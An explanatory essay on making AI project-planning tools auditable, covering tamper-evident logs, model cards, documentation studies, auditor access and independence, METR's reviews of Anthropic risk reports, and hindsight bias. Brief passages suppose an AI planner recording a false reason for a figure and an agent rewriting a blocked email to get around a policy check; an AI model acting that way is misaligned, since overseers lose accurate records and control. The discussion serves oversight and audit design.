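Each entry includes the person responsible, the reason or statement, what it applies to, any conditions, and links to supporting documents. All events share identifiers, so a reviewer can filter the log to see, for instance, whether a change came before or after its approval.

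The waiver would be useful for the generator. Suppose the planner warns that its 70-day figure conflicts with a quotation of 110 days. The bid manager could approve the baseline and add a waiver: "Accepted until the order; procurement must obtain written confirmation of 80 days or fewer." If procurement places the order without that confirmation, a reviewer can see that the condition was not met and who was responsible for meeting it. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest rules that require an approval before certain events. A scheduling tool could block publication of a revised baseline until the log contains an approval.

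They built a small working version in Python, with a command for each kind of human entry, but have not studied whether auditors or developers find such logs useful. The event types mostly cover the training, release and operation of a model. Nian and colleagues point out that these types omit an agent's steps, such as tool use, so a contractor would have to add events for searches, estimates and schedule calculations.

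### False and missing entries

A hash chain preserves an entry whether or not it is true. If the planner recorded "average of twelve past deliveries" as its reason for choosing 70 days but actually chose that figure to meet the deadline, the chain proves only that the planner wrote those words before a certain date. Nakrani describes the log as evidence of what somebody recorded and states the assumption that they recorded it honestly. Ojewale and colleagues add that the order of events does not establish that one caused another.

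An intact chain can also be incomplete. Every hash will still match if the software never logged the search that found the quotation, or if a contractor ran the planner twenty times, picked the schedule with the most convenient finish date, and logged only that run. Nian and colleagues note that a record may not show whether a step never took place or was just not recorded, and suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary. A start marker without an end marker would at least suggest that something is missing.

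Records that other people hold are a better check. The supplier probably has a dated copy of the quotation it sent. The model's provider may have counted the contractor's calls for billing. If the provider billed 400 calls that week and the log contains 20, the contractor needs to explain the difference.

### Who holds the keys and the copies

Even the highest level on the scale offers little protection if the contractor holds both the log and the only private key. The contractor could change the 70, rebuild the chain and sign it again. Nakrani recommends regularly publishing the last hash to an independent service. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a neutral party could operate the log where several organisations contribute.

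A simpler option for a construction contract is to print the hash of the baseline, the last hash of the log and the number of log entries in the contract. Both sides then have a signed copy of these values, so neither can replace the plan or its record without the other noticing. They can do the same with every approved revision. This costs almost nothing, so it would suit a small contractor that can't afford a specialist service.

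The planning software and the human approver should have separate keys. If the software can sign automatically with the bid manager's key, the signature doesn't show that the bid manager looked at what was signed.

A hash can reveal changes to a file but can't recover a lost one, so someone besides the contractor should hold a full copy. Because the log contains confidential prices, an independent custodian should hold this copy rather than the customer. The copy could be encrypted and released under conditions set in the contract. Until then, the customer needs only the hashes. An expert who reads the quotation during a dispute can calculate its hash and confirm that it is the document in the log. Ojewale and colleagues propose something similar, in which companies that can't share their records provide a signed reference to each confidential entry and a few harmless details.

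Removing an entry to delete personal data breaks the chain. The contractor can avoid this by keeping only hashes in the chain and storing the contents elsewhere. It can then delete a site worker's name from the stored contents without changing any hash in the chain, and add an entry that records who deleted it, when and why.

Short pieces of information can be guessed from their hashes. Someone who has the hash of a delivery time, for example, can hash every number from 1 to 365 and see which one matches. The software should therefore add a long random number to the content before hashing it, store that number with the content, and delete both together. A lawyer would need to decide whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between full records and data protection law but do not resolve it.

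### The EU AI Act

European law probably doesn't require a contractor to keep any of this. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as Ojewale and colleagues summarise it, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging so that regulators can verify whether a system worked as intended. The Act also requires these providers, and organisations that use the systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

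Project planning isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A planning tool might still qualify if it also did something on the list, such as assigning tasks to individual workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, or serving as a safety component in operating a power or water supply. Estimating a generator's delivery time doesn't fall under either of these uses.

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on these listed uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so a vendor whose tool might be covered should check which date now applies.

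Six months would in any case be too short for a forensic review. The generator project took 170 days, so a contractor that kept its tender log for only the minimum period could delete it at about the time the work finished, when the argument over the 30 days was beginning. The parties should agree in the contract on a retention period that runs at least until the deadline for bringing claims.

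## Summary documents and detailed logs

A planner that makes a separate model call for each of 8,000 activities produces a log with at least 8,000 entries. Nobody will read all of them before approving a baseline, so the people who sign it need a summary of a page or two. A reviewer who has to reconstruct how the planner arrived at a figure still needs the log.

Suppose the generator plan's summary contains the line "70 days, average of past deliveries". A reviewer can't use that line to recalculate the average or to find out that the software also retrieved a quotation. Published claims about AI safety have similar gaps. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. Such claims typically appear without the prompts, the instructions to the raters or the reason for the threshold.

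A log contains the search that found the quotation, but only as one entry among thousands, with no sign that the quotation could move the finish by 30 days. It also doesn't list what the plan is unsuitable for, because no step of the software produces that information. Some logs have too little detail even for reconstruction. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose log shows that it called a database but omits the query and the data returned. A reviewer with such a log would know that the planner had consulted the purchase history, but could not check the 70-day figure.

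### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

The best-known summaries in AI are model cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed them to accompany trained machine learning models. Researchers had found systematic errors in commercial systems only after companies had put them into use. For example, some face recognition software failed to detect a graduate student's face. A model card is one to two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The section on intended use also covers uses the developer advises against, an idea inspired by warning labels on food and toys. Developers should report results by group, because an average can hide poor results for one group. A sample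 card for a program that detects smiles in photographs shows that it was wrong about older men's smiles much more often than about other people's.

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) based *Datasheets for Datasets* on electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a datasheet of its operating characteristics and test results. Their questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They recommend that dataset creators read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer them as the work proceeds. One question is what the records represent and whether there are several types. A proper answer for the contractor's purchase history would have mentioned that it mixes small and large generators. Gebru and colleagues don't want software to write the answers, because the questions are supposed to make people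 reflect on what they are doing and perhaps change it. They also warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains and is not meant for tracking provenance or versions.

Model cards and datasheets each describe one component, but most AI products combine several models with other software. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) notes that a company might use the same kind of image classifier to flag harmful posts and to recommend interesting ones. It introduced a prototype system card for Instagram's post ranking, building on Instagram's earlier model cards. In mid-2023, Fortune (2023) reported plans for 22 system cards covering Facebook and Instagram. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with arguing that risk lies in the whole system, not just the model.

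For the generator plan, a card for the language model would not mention the search that found the quotation, or the faulty handover between steps that kept the quotation from the model. A system card for the AI planner could mention both, but it would apply to every plan the planner makes, as would the Auditability Card that Nian and colleagues propose for AI agents. Meta also expected its cards to go out of date as the systems changed. A plan record, by contrast, has to describe a specific version of a single plan.

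### How completely developers fill them in

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 32,111 model cards on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads.

Several later studies used different samples. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), based on research that dates back to a 2023 conference, checked the pages of 100 popular datasets on four websites. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using a tool that converts the public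 information about a model into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what went into it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) used 48 popular models with cards of at least 1,000 words. These cards ought to be among the best.

| Study | Sample | Often present | Often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 model cards | Training (74%) | Limitations (17%), evaluation (15%), environmental impact (2%) |
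| Rondina and colleagues | 100 datasets | Earlier uses (95%), number of records (90%) | Uses to avoid (2%), handling of old versions (0%) |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 model cards | Architecture, metrics, computing needs (each over 90%) | Interpretability (about 20%) |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | Name, type, version (100%) | Datasets (39%), limitations (17%), safety risks (10%) |
| Toma and colleagues | 48 long model cards | Intended uses (100%), caveats (94%) | Uses to avoid (60%), decision thresholds (6%) |

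All percentages are the share of cards or pages that contain the item. Limitations appear in 17% in both the 2022 data and the 2026 study, so there is no sign of improvement, although the two studies measured this differently. Some of the gaps may come from the measurement. Erfan and colleagues' tool found an intended use for none of the 97,940 models, whereas Toma and colleagues found one in every card they read, so the tool probably fails to extract it.

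Software can also overstate how much a document explains. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect the sections, and found a training section in 74% of cards. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected cards by hand and reported that 80% gave no insight into how developers had trained the model. Different samples may account for some of the gap, but a card can also easily contain the word "training" without explaining how the model was trained.

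Developers seem to fill in what they already have in a file and leave out what requires judgement or would reveal a weakness. In an internal Hugging Face study that Liang and colleagues cite, the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. Links to papers or systems that use the dataset were present for 92% and 100% of datasets on two of the four websites and for none on the other two. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to whether the site has a field for the information. Mamirov and colleagues add that good documentation is expensive, may reveal trade secrets, and needs cooperation between teams that normally work separately, while few people check the result. Competing standards are another problem, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings.

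A contractor has a further reason to leave out weaknesses, because the customer could later quote them in a claim. Without a form with a section for weaknesses, a plan summary would probably contain many dates and very little about what could make them wrong.

### What a plan needs that a model card lacks

Much of the model card carries over. A plan also has a version, intended uses, limits and data behind it. Evaluation carries over too, as a comparison of the planner's estimates with past results, and the advice to break results down by group turns out to be important for the generator. Against the twelve past deliveries, the 70-day estimate is, on average, 20 days too long for the eight small generators and 40 days too short for the four large ones:

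average error = (8 × 20 − 4 × 40) ÷ 12 = 0

The estimate is an average, so its average error on the deliveries used to calculate it is always zero. Reporting only that error would make the estimate look perfect. A fair test needs deliveries that the planner did not use.

The other fields have no counterpart on a model card because reading a card doesn't oblige anyone to use the model. A baseline commits two companies to dates and individual people to duties. The record therefore needs the approver's name, the assumptions in force at the time of approval, and the options the approver rejected. It should also state when the baseline stops being a valid measure and whether people may use it to assign blame.

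### The complete record for the generator project

The summary below assumes that the AI planner read the quotation, kept its own figure of 70 days and recorded the conflict. The log entry numbers are invented, but the entries follow the separate formats for assumptions, sources and rejected alternatives.

| Line | Summary | Log entry | Completed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Tender schedule, version 3, and the hash of its file | 201 | Software |
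| Planner | Software and model versions, settings, instructions | 1 | Software |
| Sources | Purchase history, version 4; tender file, with a quotation of 110 days for the generator | 14, 22 | Software |
| Dates | Site handover on day 0; finish on day 140 | 188 | Software |
| Critical path | Site preparation, structure, electrical installation, commissioning; the generator has 10 days of float | 189 | Software |
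| Past accuracy | 70 days is 20 too long for small generators and 40 too short for large ones | 190 | Software |
| Main assumptions | Generator on site by day 80 (at 110 days, the finish moves to day 170); site handover on day 0 (10 days late moves it to day 150) | 63, 64 | AI planner |
| Stated reason for 70 days | Past average; quotation appears padded | 62 | AI planner |
| Limits | The plan does not check whether crews are available | 65 | AI planner |
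| Rejected option | Second supplier: 80 days, $400,000 more; better if the first needs over 100 days | 71 | AI planner |
| Left out | 29 assumptions with effects below 10 days, a cutoff the bid manager chose | 191 | Software |
| Duty | Obtain written confirmation of 80 days or fewer before ordering | 202 | Procurement manager |
| Accepted risk | The contractor keeps the 70 days until the order, despite the quotation | 203 | Bid manager |
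| Withdrawal | Without that confirmation, the contractor must propose a new baseline; the completion date stays at day 140 unless the customer agrees to move it | 204 | Bid manager and customer's project manager |
| Use in disputes | To measure delay between the parties; not to judge individual employees | 205 | Bid manager and customer's project manager |
| Approval | Version 3 is the baseline | 206 | Bid manager and customer's project manager |

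Software fills in the lines that take no judgement, such as versions and calculated dates. The AI planner writes the lines that depend on its reading of the documents. Anyone who accepts a risk or a duty signs for it. The procurement manager signs separately because it would be unfair to hold someone responsible for a task they never agreed to and may not have heard of.

Gebru and colleagues' objection to automatic documentation applies to the signed lines. If the planner drafts the accepted risk and the bid manager only clicks a button, nobody has had to think about the quotation. The bid manager should write that line from scratch, and might well ring the supplier while doing so. This needn't take long, since a member of Liang and colleagues' team wrote detailed cards for 42 models at an average of 40 minutes each. If the generator takes 110 days, the project will be 30 days late, which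 will cost $600,000.

The withdrawal line separates the plan from the promised completion date. If the generator can't arrive by day 80, the 140-day schedule is no longer a sensible guide, but the contractor still owes the customer completion by day 140. If the line left out that obligation, a contractor could escape its completion date by showing that its own plan had been poor.

If the contractor gives the customer only the hashes of confidential lines, the approval should list which lines the customer saw. But full disclosure can help the contractor, because a customer who knew about the 110 days when it approved the 70 would find it harder to claim later that the contractor had misled it.

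In a dispute, the reviewer can start from the page and open the entries it cites. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a log should let auditors export selected entries along with the hashes that show they are intact. For this summary, the export would contain 18 entries instead of thousands. The reviewer still needs access to the rest, because whoever chose what to include may have left something out.

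### Using the plan to assign blame

One of Mitchell and colleagues' sample cards describes a program that scores how toxic an online comment is. The uses it rules out include judging specific individuals. A plan needs a similar exclusion because, without one, the baseline can end up as evidence about anyone connected with the project, including people who had no say in it.

The line in the example lets the parties use the baseline against each other, which is its purpose, but not against employees. For instance, the contractor could not cite the planned 60 days for the structure in a site manager's performance review when an AI planner had set that duration and the site manager had never accepted it. The procurement manager's duty, however, is in its own signed entry, so the contractor can check, without relying on the planned durations, whether the procurement manager carried it out.

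Contractors may want a broader disclaimer, such as "for planning purposes only". Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89% of the limitations sections in the 100 most downloaded models' cards, compared with 12% across all cards. The customer should refuse a disclaimer that rules out every use in a dispute, because it would leave the parties without an agreed measure of delay.

The line also has to fit the contract. In many construction contracts, both parties acknowledge that the baseline is realistic, but this summary shows that the baseline's most important assumption conflicts with a quotation. The contract should state whether the acknowledgement or the summary prevails. Even then, a tribunal may read the line narrowly or decide that it does not bind people who never signed it. A lawyer would also need to check the wording for the country concerned.

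### Boilerplate and how to detect it

People who have filled in many forms will object that this one will soon contain the same phrases on every project, and the evidence largely supports them. Nearly all of the 97,940 models that Erfan and colleagues studied had a description, but only 211 of those descriptions, or 0.2%, went beyond placeholder text. In Liang and colleagues' study, about 85% of the environmental impact sections matched the template of a tool that builds models and writes part of the model card.

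Language models produce boilerplate too. Toma and colleagues asked one to rearrange existing cards under standard headings without adding anything. In 15 of the 48 cards, it added unsupported text about the intended users, usually by listing more user groups than the original did. In 10, it copied the template's description of the ethics section into the card as though it were the content. An AI planner could fill 16 lines with such text in seconds.

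Making a field compulsory therefore ensures that it contains text, but not that the text is informative. Standard wording isn't always a fault, though. Liang and colleagues welcomed the environmental sections despite the template, because the tools help developers track their emissions. "Generator on site by day 80" could also be standard wording, as long as the 80 comes from this project's network.

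The simplest check is to compare each line with the template and with the contractor's earlier summaries. If "durations are based on historical averages" appears on every project, the approver learns nothing about this generator from it. A language model can defeat this check by rewording the sentence each time, so somebody also has to judge the content. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models classify each item of documentation as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and took the majority vote. This cost less than six cents per AI model, but text that sounds specific scores well even when the detail is invented.

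A false statement is less likely to pass a comparison with the log. Toma and colleagues also had a model write cards from scratch, with a citation for every statement. Other models judged 26 of the 48 cards fully correct, and about 60% of the errors in the rest were mismatches between a statement and its cited source. Many of those mismatches involved numbers, which software can check automatically, for example by opening entry 63 and confirming that it contains day 80.

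A line can match its source but omit a conflict with another document. One generated card listed 80 frequency channels for a speech recognition model and cited the research paper, but the model's configuration file listed 128. Software should therefore also search the project documents for conflicting figures, which would find the 110 days even if the planner had left them out of the summary.

Sensitivity runs can also expose boilerplate, because the lines on sources and main assumptions should change when the quotation changes. After a few years, the contractor can count how often the summaries listed the cause of a delay. If ten projects finish late and the summaries listed the cause of only one, the form isn't working, even if its lines look specific.

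None of these checks shows whether the approvers read what they signed. To test this, the contractor could occasionally give them a practice summary with a planted contradiction, such as a generator that arrives on day 110 and electrical installation that starts on day 80, and see who notices.

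## What an auditor can decide from the record

Suppose the generator dispute goes ahead and the contractor hands its plan record to an auditor. Nian and colleagues, who proposed the four-level scale for protecting an agent's logs, distinguish accountability, auditing and auditability. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether the system followed the rules and who is responsible if it didn't. Auditing is the work of finding that out by reconstructing events from evidence. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and discloses enough trustworthy evidence for that work to succeed. The contractor can hire an auditor in November, but the plan will be auditable only if the planner kept that evidence in March.

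### Five conditions for a verdict

In this framework, a full verdict covers what action was taken, in what context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and why the evidence is trustworthy. Each part depends on a different quality of the record.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the generator record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a search of the tender file but not the text it returned |
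| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier schedule that finished on day 170 |
| Policy checkability | Is it possible to decide whether the planner followed the rules? | The contractor requires approval to depart from a quotation, but the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the planner but not the person who told it to finish by day 140 |
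| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | The contractor could have edited the log |

Nian and colleagues illustrate lifecycle coverage with an agent that tries to send an email. A policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the first version passed the check or the agent found a way around it. An auditor would also judge a figure of 70 days differently if the planner chose it only after a schedule with 110 days had missed the contract date.

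The framework also defines scores, including the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details that are preserved for each logged action. A planner that logs all 8,000 of its estimates, but only two of the five details an auditor needs for each, scores 100% on the first and 40% on the second.

Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how high the scores should be. They have not yet audited any system from start to finish, and their evidence comes from tools they built themselves. A tribunal also has to decide a case even when the log is poor. The five dimensions are therefore more useful for designing a plan record than for testing whether a verdict is possible.

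### Questions the log cannot answer

The framework includes a short proposition about missing fields. If deciding whether the planner followed a rule requires certain fields, and the log omits one of them from every step that could have contained it, the answer is undecidable rather than "complied" or "violated". The proof takes one line because the decision needs every required field and the whole log lacks one. Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result. It matters in practice because a longer log doesn't help if every entry lacks the same field.

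Suppose the planner's log keeps only the sources that the plan cites. For the generator, it contains the purchase history. There are at least two ways this could have come about:

- The planner found the 110-day quotation, and a later step dropped it.
- The planner never opened the page with the quotation.

Both produce the same log, so no analysis of that log can show whether the planner saw the quotation. An auditor might want to check four rules against it:

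| Rule | Log of cited sources and approvals | Log that also keeps retrieved text and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Every duration has a source | Decidable | Decidable |
| The planner retrieved each source it cites | Undecidable | Decidable |
| The model received every figure the software found for a duration | Undecidable | Decidable |
| An authorised person approved the baseline | Decidable | Decidable |

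An auditor can decide half the rules from the first log, but that share is a poor measure of the log's value because the rules that can't be decided include the one the dispute depends on.

The proposition covers only what an auditor can establish from the log. The auditor might still learn from the model provider's records or a colleague's email that the planner had the quotation. The proposition also applies only to rules that software can check mechanically. An auditor can't determine from any field whether the planner had good grounds to consider the quotation padded, but can assess the grounds that were recorded.

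The parties can find gaps in the record early by writing down the questions they would ask in a dispute and trying to answer them from the log of a trial run. If they can't answer a question right after the trial run, they won't be able to answer it years later.

### Identifying authors without a log

Sometimes an auditor has only the text an agent wrote, because the log is gone or someone pasted the text into an email without it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to recover part of the missing information from the text itself. The method is for systems in which several AI agents each write part of a document. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor with a register of the keys scores each stretch of text against all of them and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

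With four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of the tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini, working from the text alone, got at most 32% right. A harder test was to identify which agent had caused a failure from the transcript of the failed run. Three existing procedures identified the right agent in 0% to 4.2% of cases after the researchers removed the agents' names, and in 21.5% to 24.5% with names recovered by the new method. Even with complete transcripts, these procedures were right only 35% to 54% of the time, so assigning blame among agents is difficult even with a good log.

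The method works only if the developer installed it before the agents wrote anything and the auditor has the keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it. For the generator, the method might show that the agent that estimates durations wrote the paragraph justifying the 70 days, but the figure itself is too short to carry a statistical signal. If nobody recorded whether that agent had received the quotation, the auditor couldn't recover that from the text.

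Nian and colleagues propose a one-page disclosure for AI agents, the Auditability Card, which has six questions. The last is whether the system has any such fallback. The other five follow the dimensions and cover which actions the system records, which phases it covers, which rules software can check, how far back the chain of responsibility goes, and what protects the record. In the card for their own tool, Aegis, they report that it captures who made a call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it, and that it cannot recover missing logs. A contractor could ask vendors for such a card before buying an AI planner. It should then test the answers on a trial plan, since vendors complete the card themselves.

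### Internal audits and outside access

The best-known procedure for auditing an AI system from inside a company is in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which Raji, Smart and colleagues published in 2020. They adapted it from fields such as aerospace and medical devices, and it takes place before the system goes into use. It has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm.
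2. Mapping: they identify the people who build it and the people it affects, and interview some of them.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the developers should have produced, including model cards and datasheets.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs and write a report.

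A contractor could run this procedure before it first bids with an AI planner. In the testing stage, its internal auditors could add a quotation that contradicts the purchase history to an old tender file, then check whether the planner detects the conflict. This would expose a faulty handover between steps while it is still easy to repair. Internal auditors can see almost everything, but they work for the company whose system they are judging, so a customer has little reason to accept their word.

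Outside auditors may have too little access to examine a plan properly. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that a rigorous audit requires more than the ability to query a model. They distinguish query access from access to the model's internal workings and from access to surrounding material, such as documentation, data and the developer's own test results. For a disputed plan, the surrounding material is usually the most valuable because it includes the prompt and the retrieved documents. Birhane and colleagues (2024), cited by Nian and colleagues, document structural barriers that can deny auditors the access and resources they need. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the consensus document from the Singapore meeting, make auditability one of ten principles for managing AI agents and call for secure access for independent third parties.

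### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Access can also matter a lot when METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviews AI companies. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports on the risks of its models and has let METR read versions that aren't public. These reports cover catastrophic risks rather than late generators, but the party under review still decides what others may read.

The arrangement began with a trial in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. METR writes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it received drafts both with and without redactions, so it could see exactly what would be withheld from the public.

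In October 2026, METR reviewed part of a later report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They did not have the level of access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators. A reviewer who has only the report can test its reasoning but has to take much of the evidence on trust, like an auditor who receives the contractor's summary without the log. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

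Withheld figures did affect METR's view of another claim. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence leaves out how close the estimate was to two, though it isn't false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A plan summary that gives "70 days" without the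 range up to 110 can mislead readers in the same way.

METR has a useful way of handling material it can't publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An expert in a construction dispute who has read a confidential quotation could do the same, so that the customer would know when a finding depends on a document it hasn't seen and could ask the tribunal for access.

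### Auditors chosen by one side

Access doesn't make an auditor independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses these ties and says that it works in a shared building that hosts some AI company staff. These facts make it harder for an outsider to rely on a favourable review, though they don't show that any particular review was wrong.

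In construction disputes, each side normally hires its own delay expert. In 2013, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether working for one side affects experts' assessments. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from the same files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to assign higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The experts used standard scoring instruments, which leave less room for judgement than a choice among six methods of delay analysis.

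Changing who selects and pays the auditor can help make audits more accurate. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment reported in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had auditors randomly assigned to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

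The parties to a construction contract can copy much of this cheaply by naming a neutral body to appoint the auditor, splitting the fee, and giving the auditor a right to the full record that neither side can withdraw later.

### Four possible findings

In the generator example, the same 40-day delay in delivery could lead an auditor to any of four findings.

| Finding | What the evidence might show |
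|---|---|
| The plan was unsound when made | The contractor had a quotation of 110 days before it signed, and no good reason to expect 70 |
| The work was badly done | The contractor ordered the generator on day 40, and the supplier took the planned 70 days |
| Circumstances changed | The supplier had confirmed 70 days in writing, but a fire then closed its factory for 40 days |
| The record cannot settle it | The only surviving evidence is the line "70 days, average of past deliveries" |

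The generator arrives on day 110 in every row, so the auditor can't tell the rows apart by delivery date alone. The auditor can distinguish the first three rows using the order date, the supplier's letters and the tender file.

In the example, procurement started on day 0 and the supplier took the 110 days it had quoted, so neither a late order nor a problem at the factory explains the delay. The auditor still has to decide whether the plan was sound, which depends on why the planner used 70 days instead of the quoted 110. If the record shows that this supplier had beaten each of its last three quotations by 40 days, the figure was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. If the record gives no reason, the auditor may be unable to say whether the planner had one. But the contractor would still have had the quotation on file, and the auditor can ask whether any competent planner would have chosen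 70 days with that evidence.

An auditor can reach more than one finding about the same project. The customer's late handover was a change in circumstances, whatever the auditor concludes about the generator. If the procurement manager accepted a duty to obtain written confirmation and ignored it, the work was also badly done.

Even if an auditor finds that the plan was sound, the contractor still owes damages, because it promised completion by day 140 and accepted the risk of a late supplier. The finding matters more for other questions, such as whether the contractor can recover part of its loss from the software vendor or should discipline the bid manager.

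### Who pays when the record is silent

Under the fourth finding, one party still bears the loss. Usually the party that makes a claim has to prove it. The contractor wants a 10-day extension, worth $200,000 at $20,000 a day, and normally gets nothing if the record can't show that the handover delayed completion. But if the customer alleges that the contractor knew 70 days was impossible, the customer has to prove that, so a record that doesn't show what the planner read helps the contractor.

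Courts have long been able to presume that withheld evidence was unfavourable to the party withholding it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality. Modern rules are narrower. In US federal civil cases, a court may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. The presumption therefore does not apply to a contractor that carelessly loses its log, or to one whose software never recorded the prompt.

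This gives a contractor an incentive not to have a record if it would help the customer. The easiest way to avoid having one is to buy a planner that doesn't keep records.

The contract can list the fields that the contractor must keep. If one is missing, the tribunal would presume against the contractor on what that field would have shown, unless other evidence shows otherwise. For example, if the contractor failed to keep the retrieved text, the tribunal would presume that the planner had found the quotation, but not that the whole schedule was worthless. The contractor should bear this risk because it chose the software and could have kept the text for very little money.

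An exception seems fair when the gap is in a system that the customer told the contractor to use, or when privacy law made the contractor delete the data. If the software vendor loses the log, the customer can still rely on the presumption, so the contractor needs a clause in its software contract that lets it recover its losses from the vendor. A small firm may be unable to negotiate such a clause, which is a reason to keep the list of compulsory fields short.

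### Judging a plan after the outcome is known

A reviewer reads even a complete record knowing that the generator took 110 days, and that knowledge can bias their judgment. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Those who didn't know how it had ended put the probability of a British victory at about 34%. Others, who were told that the British had won, judged that the same account made a British victory about 57% likely. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates were still too high. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of this hindsight bias and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

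A shift of that size could reverse a reviewer's verdict on the generator. The second supplier's offer was worth taking only if the chance of a 110-day delivery exceeded two-thirds, so a planner who put it at 50% was right to refuse. If hindsight adds 23 percentage points, as it did for the British victory, the reviewer would put the chance at 73% and conclude that the refusal was a mistake.

People also rate a decision as worse when it ends badly, even if they agree on the odds. Baron and Hershey showed this in five studies in 1988. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants knew everything the physician had known, but rated the physician's thinking as better when the patient survived than when the patient died. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. When Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first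 study with 692 people in 2023, the ratings differed by about 0.77 standard deviations.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) studied hindsight in a setting closer to a legal dispute. Participants considered whether a city should pay for a drawbridge operator through the winter to prevent a flood, a precaution that was justified if the chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Among those who decided in advance, 24% favoured hiring the operator. Others were told that a flood had occurred, and 57% of them judged the city negligent for not hiring one. A third group was also told of the flood, but was warned about hindsight and advised to imagine how events might have gone differently. The warning made no significant difference.

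Those participants were students, but Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) also found hindsight bias among US federal magistrate judges. In later experiments by the same researchers, though, what a search had found hardly influenced judges' rulings on whether the police had had good reason to search. Legal training and detailed rules may protect against the bias in some kinds of decision.

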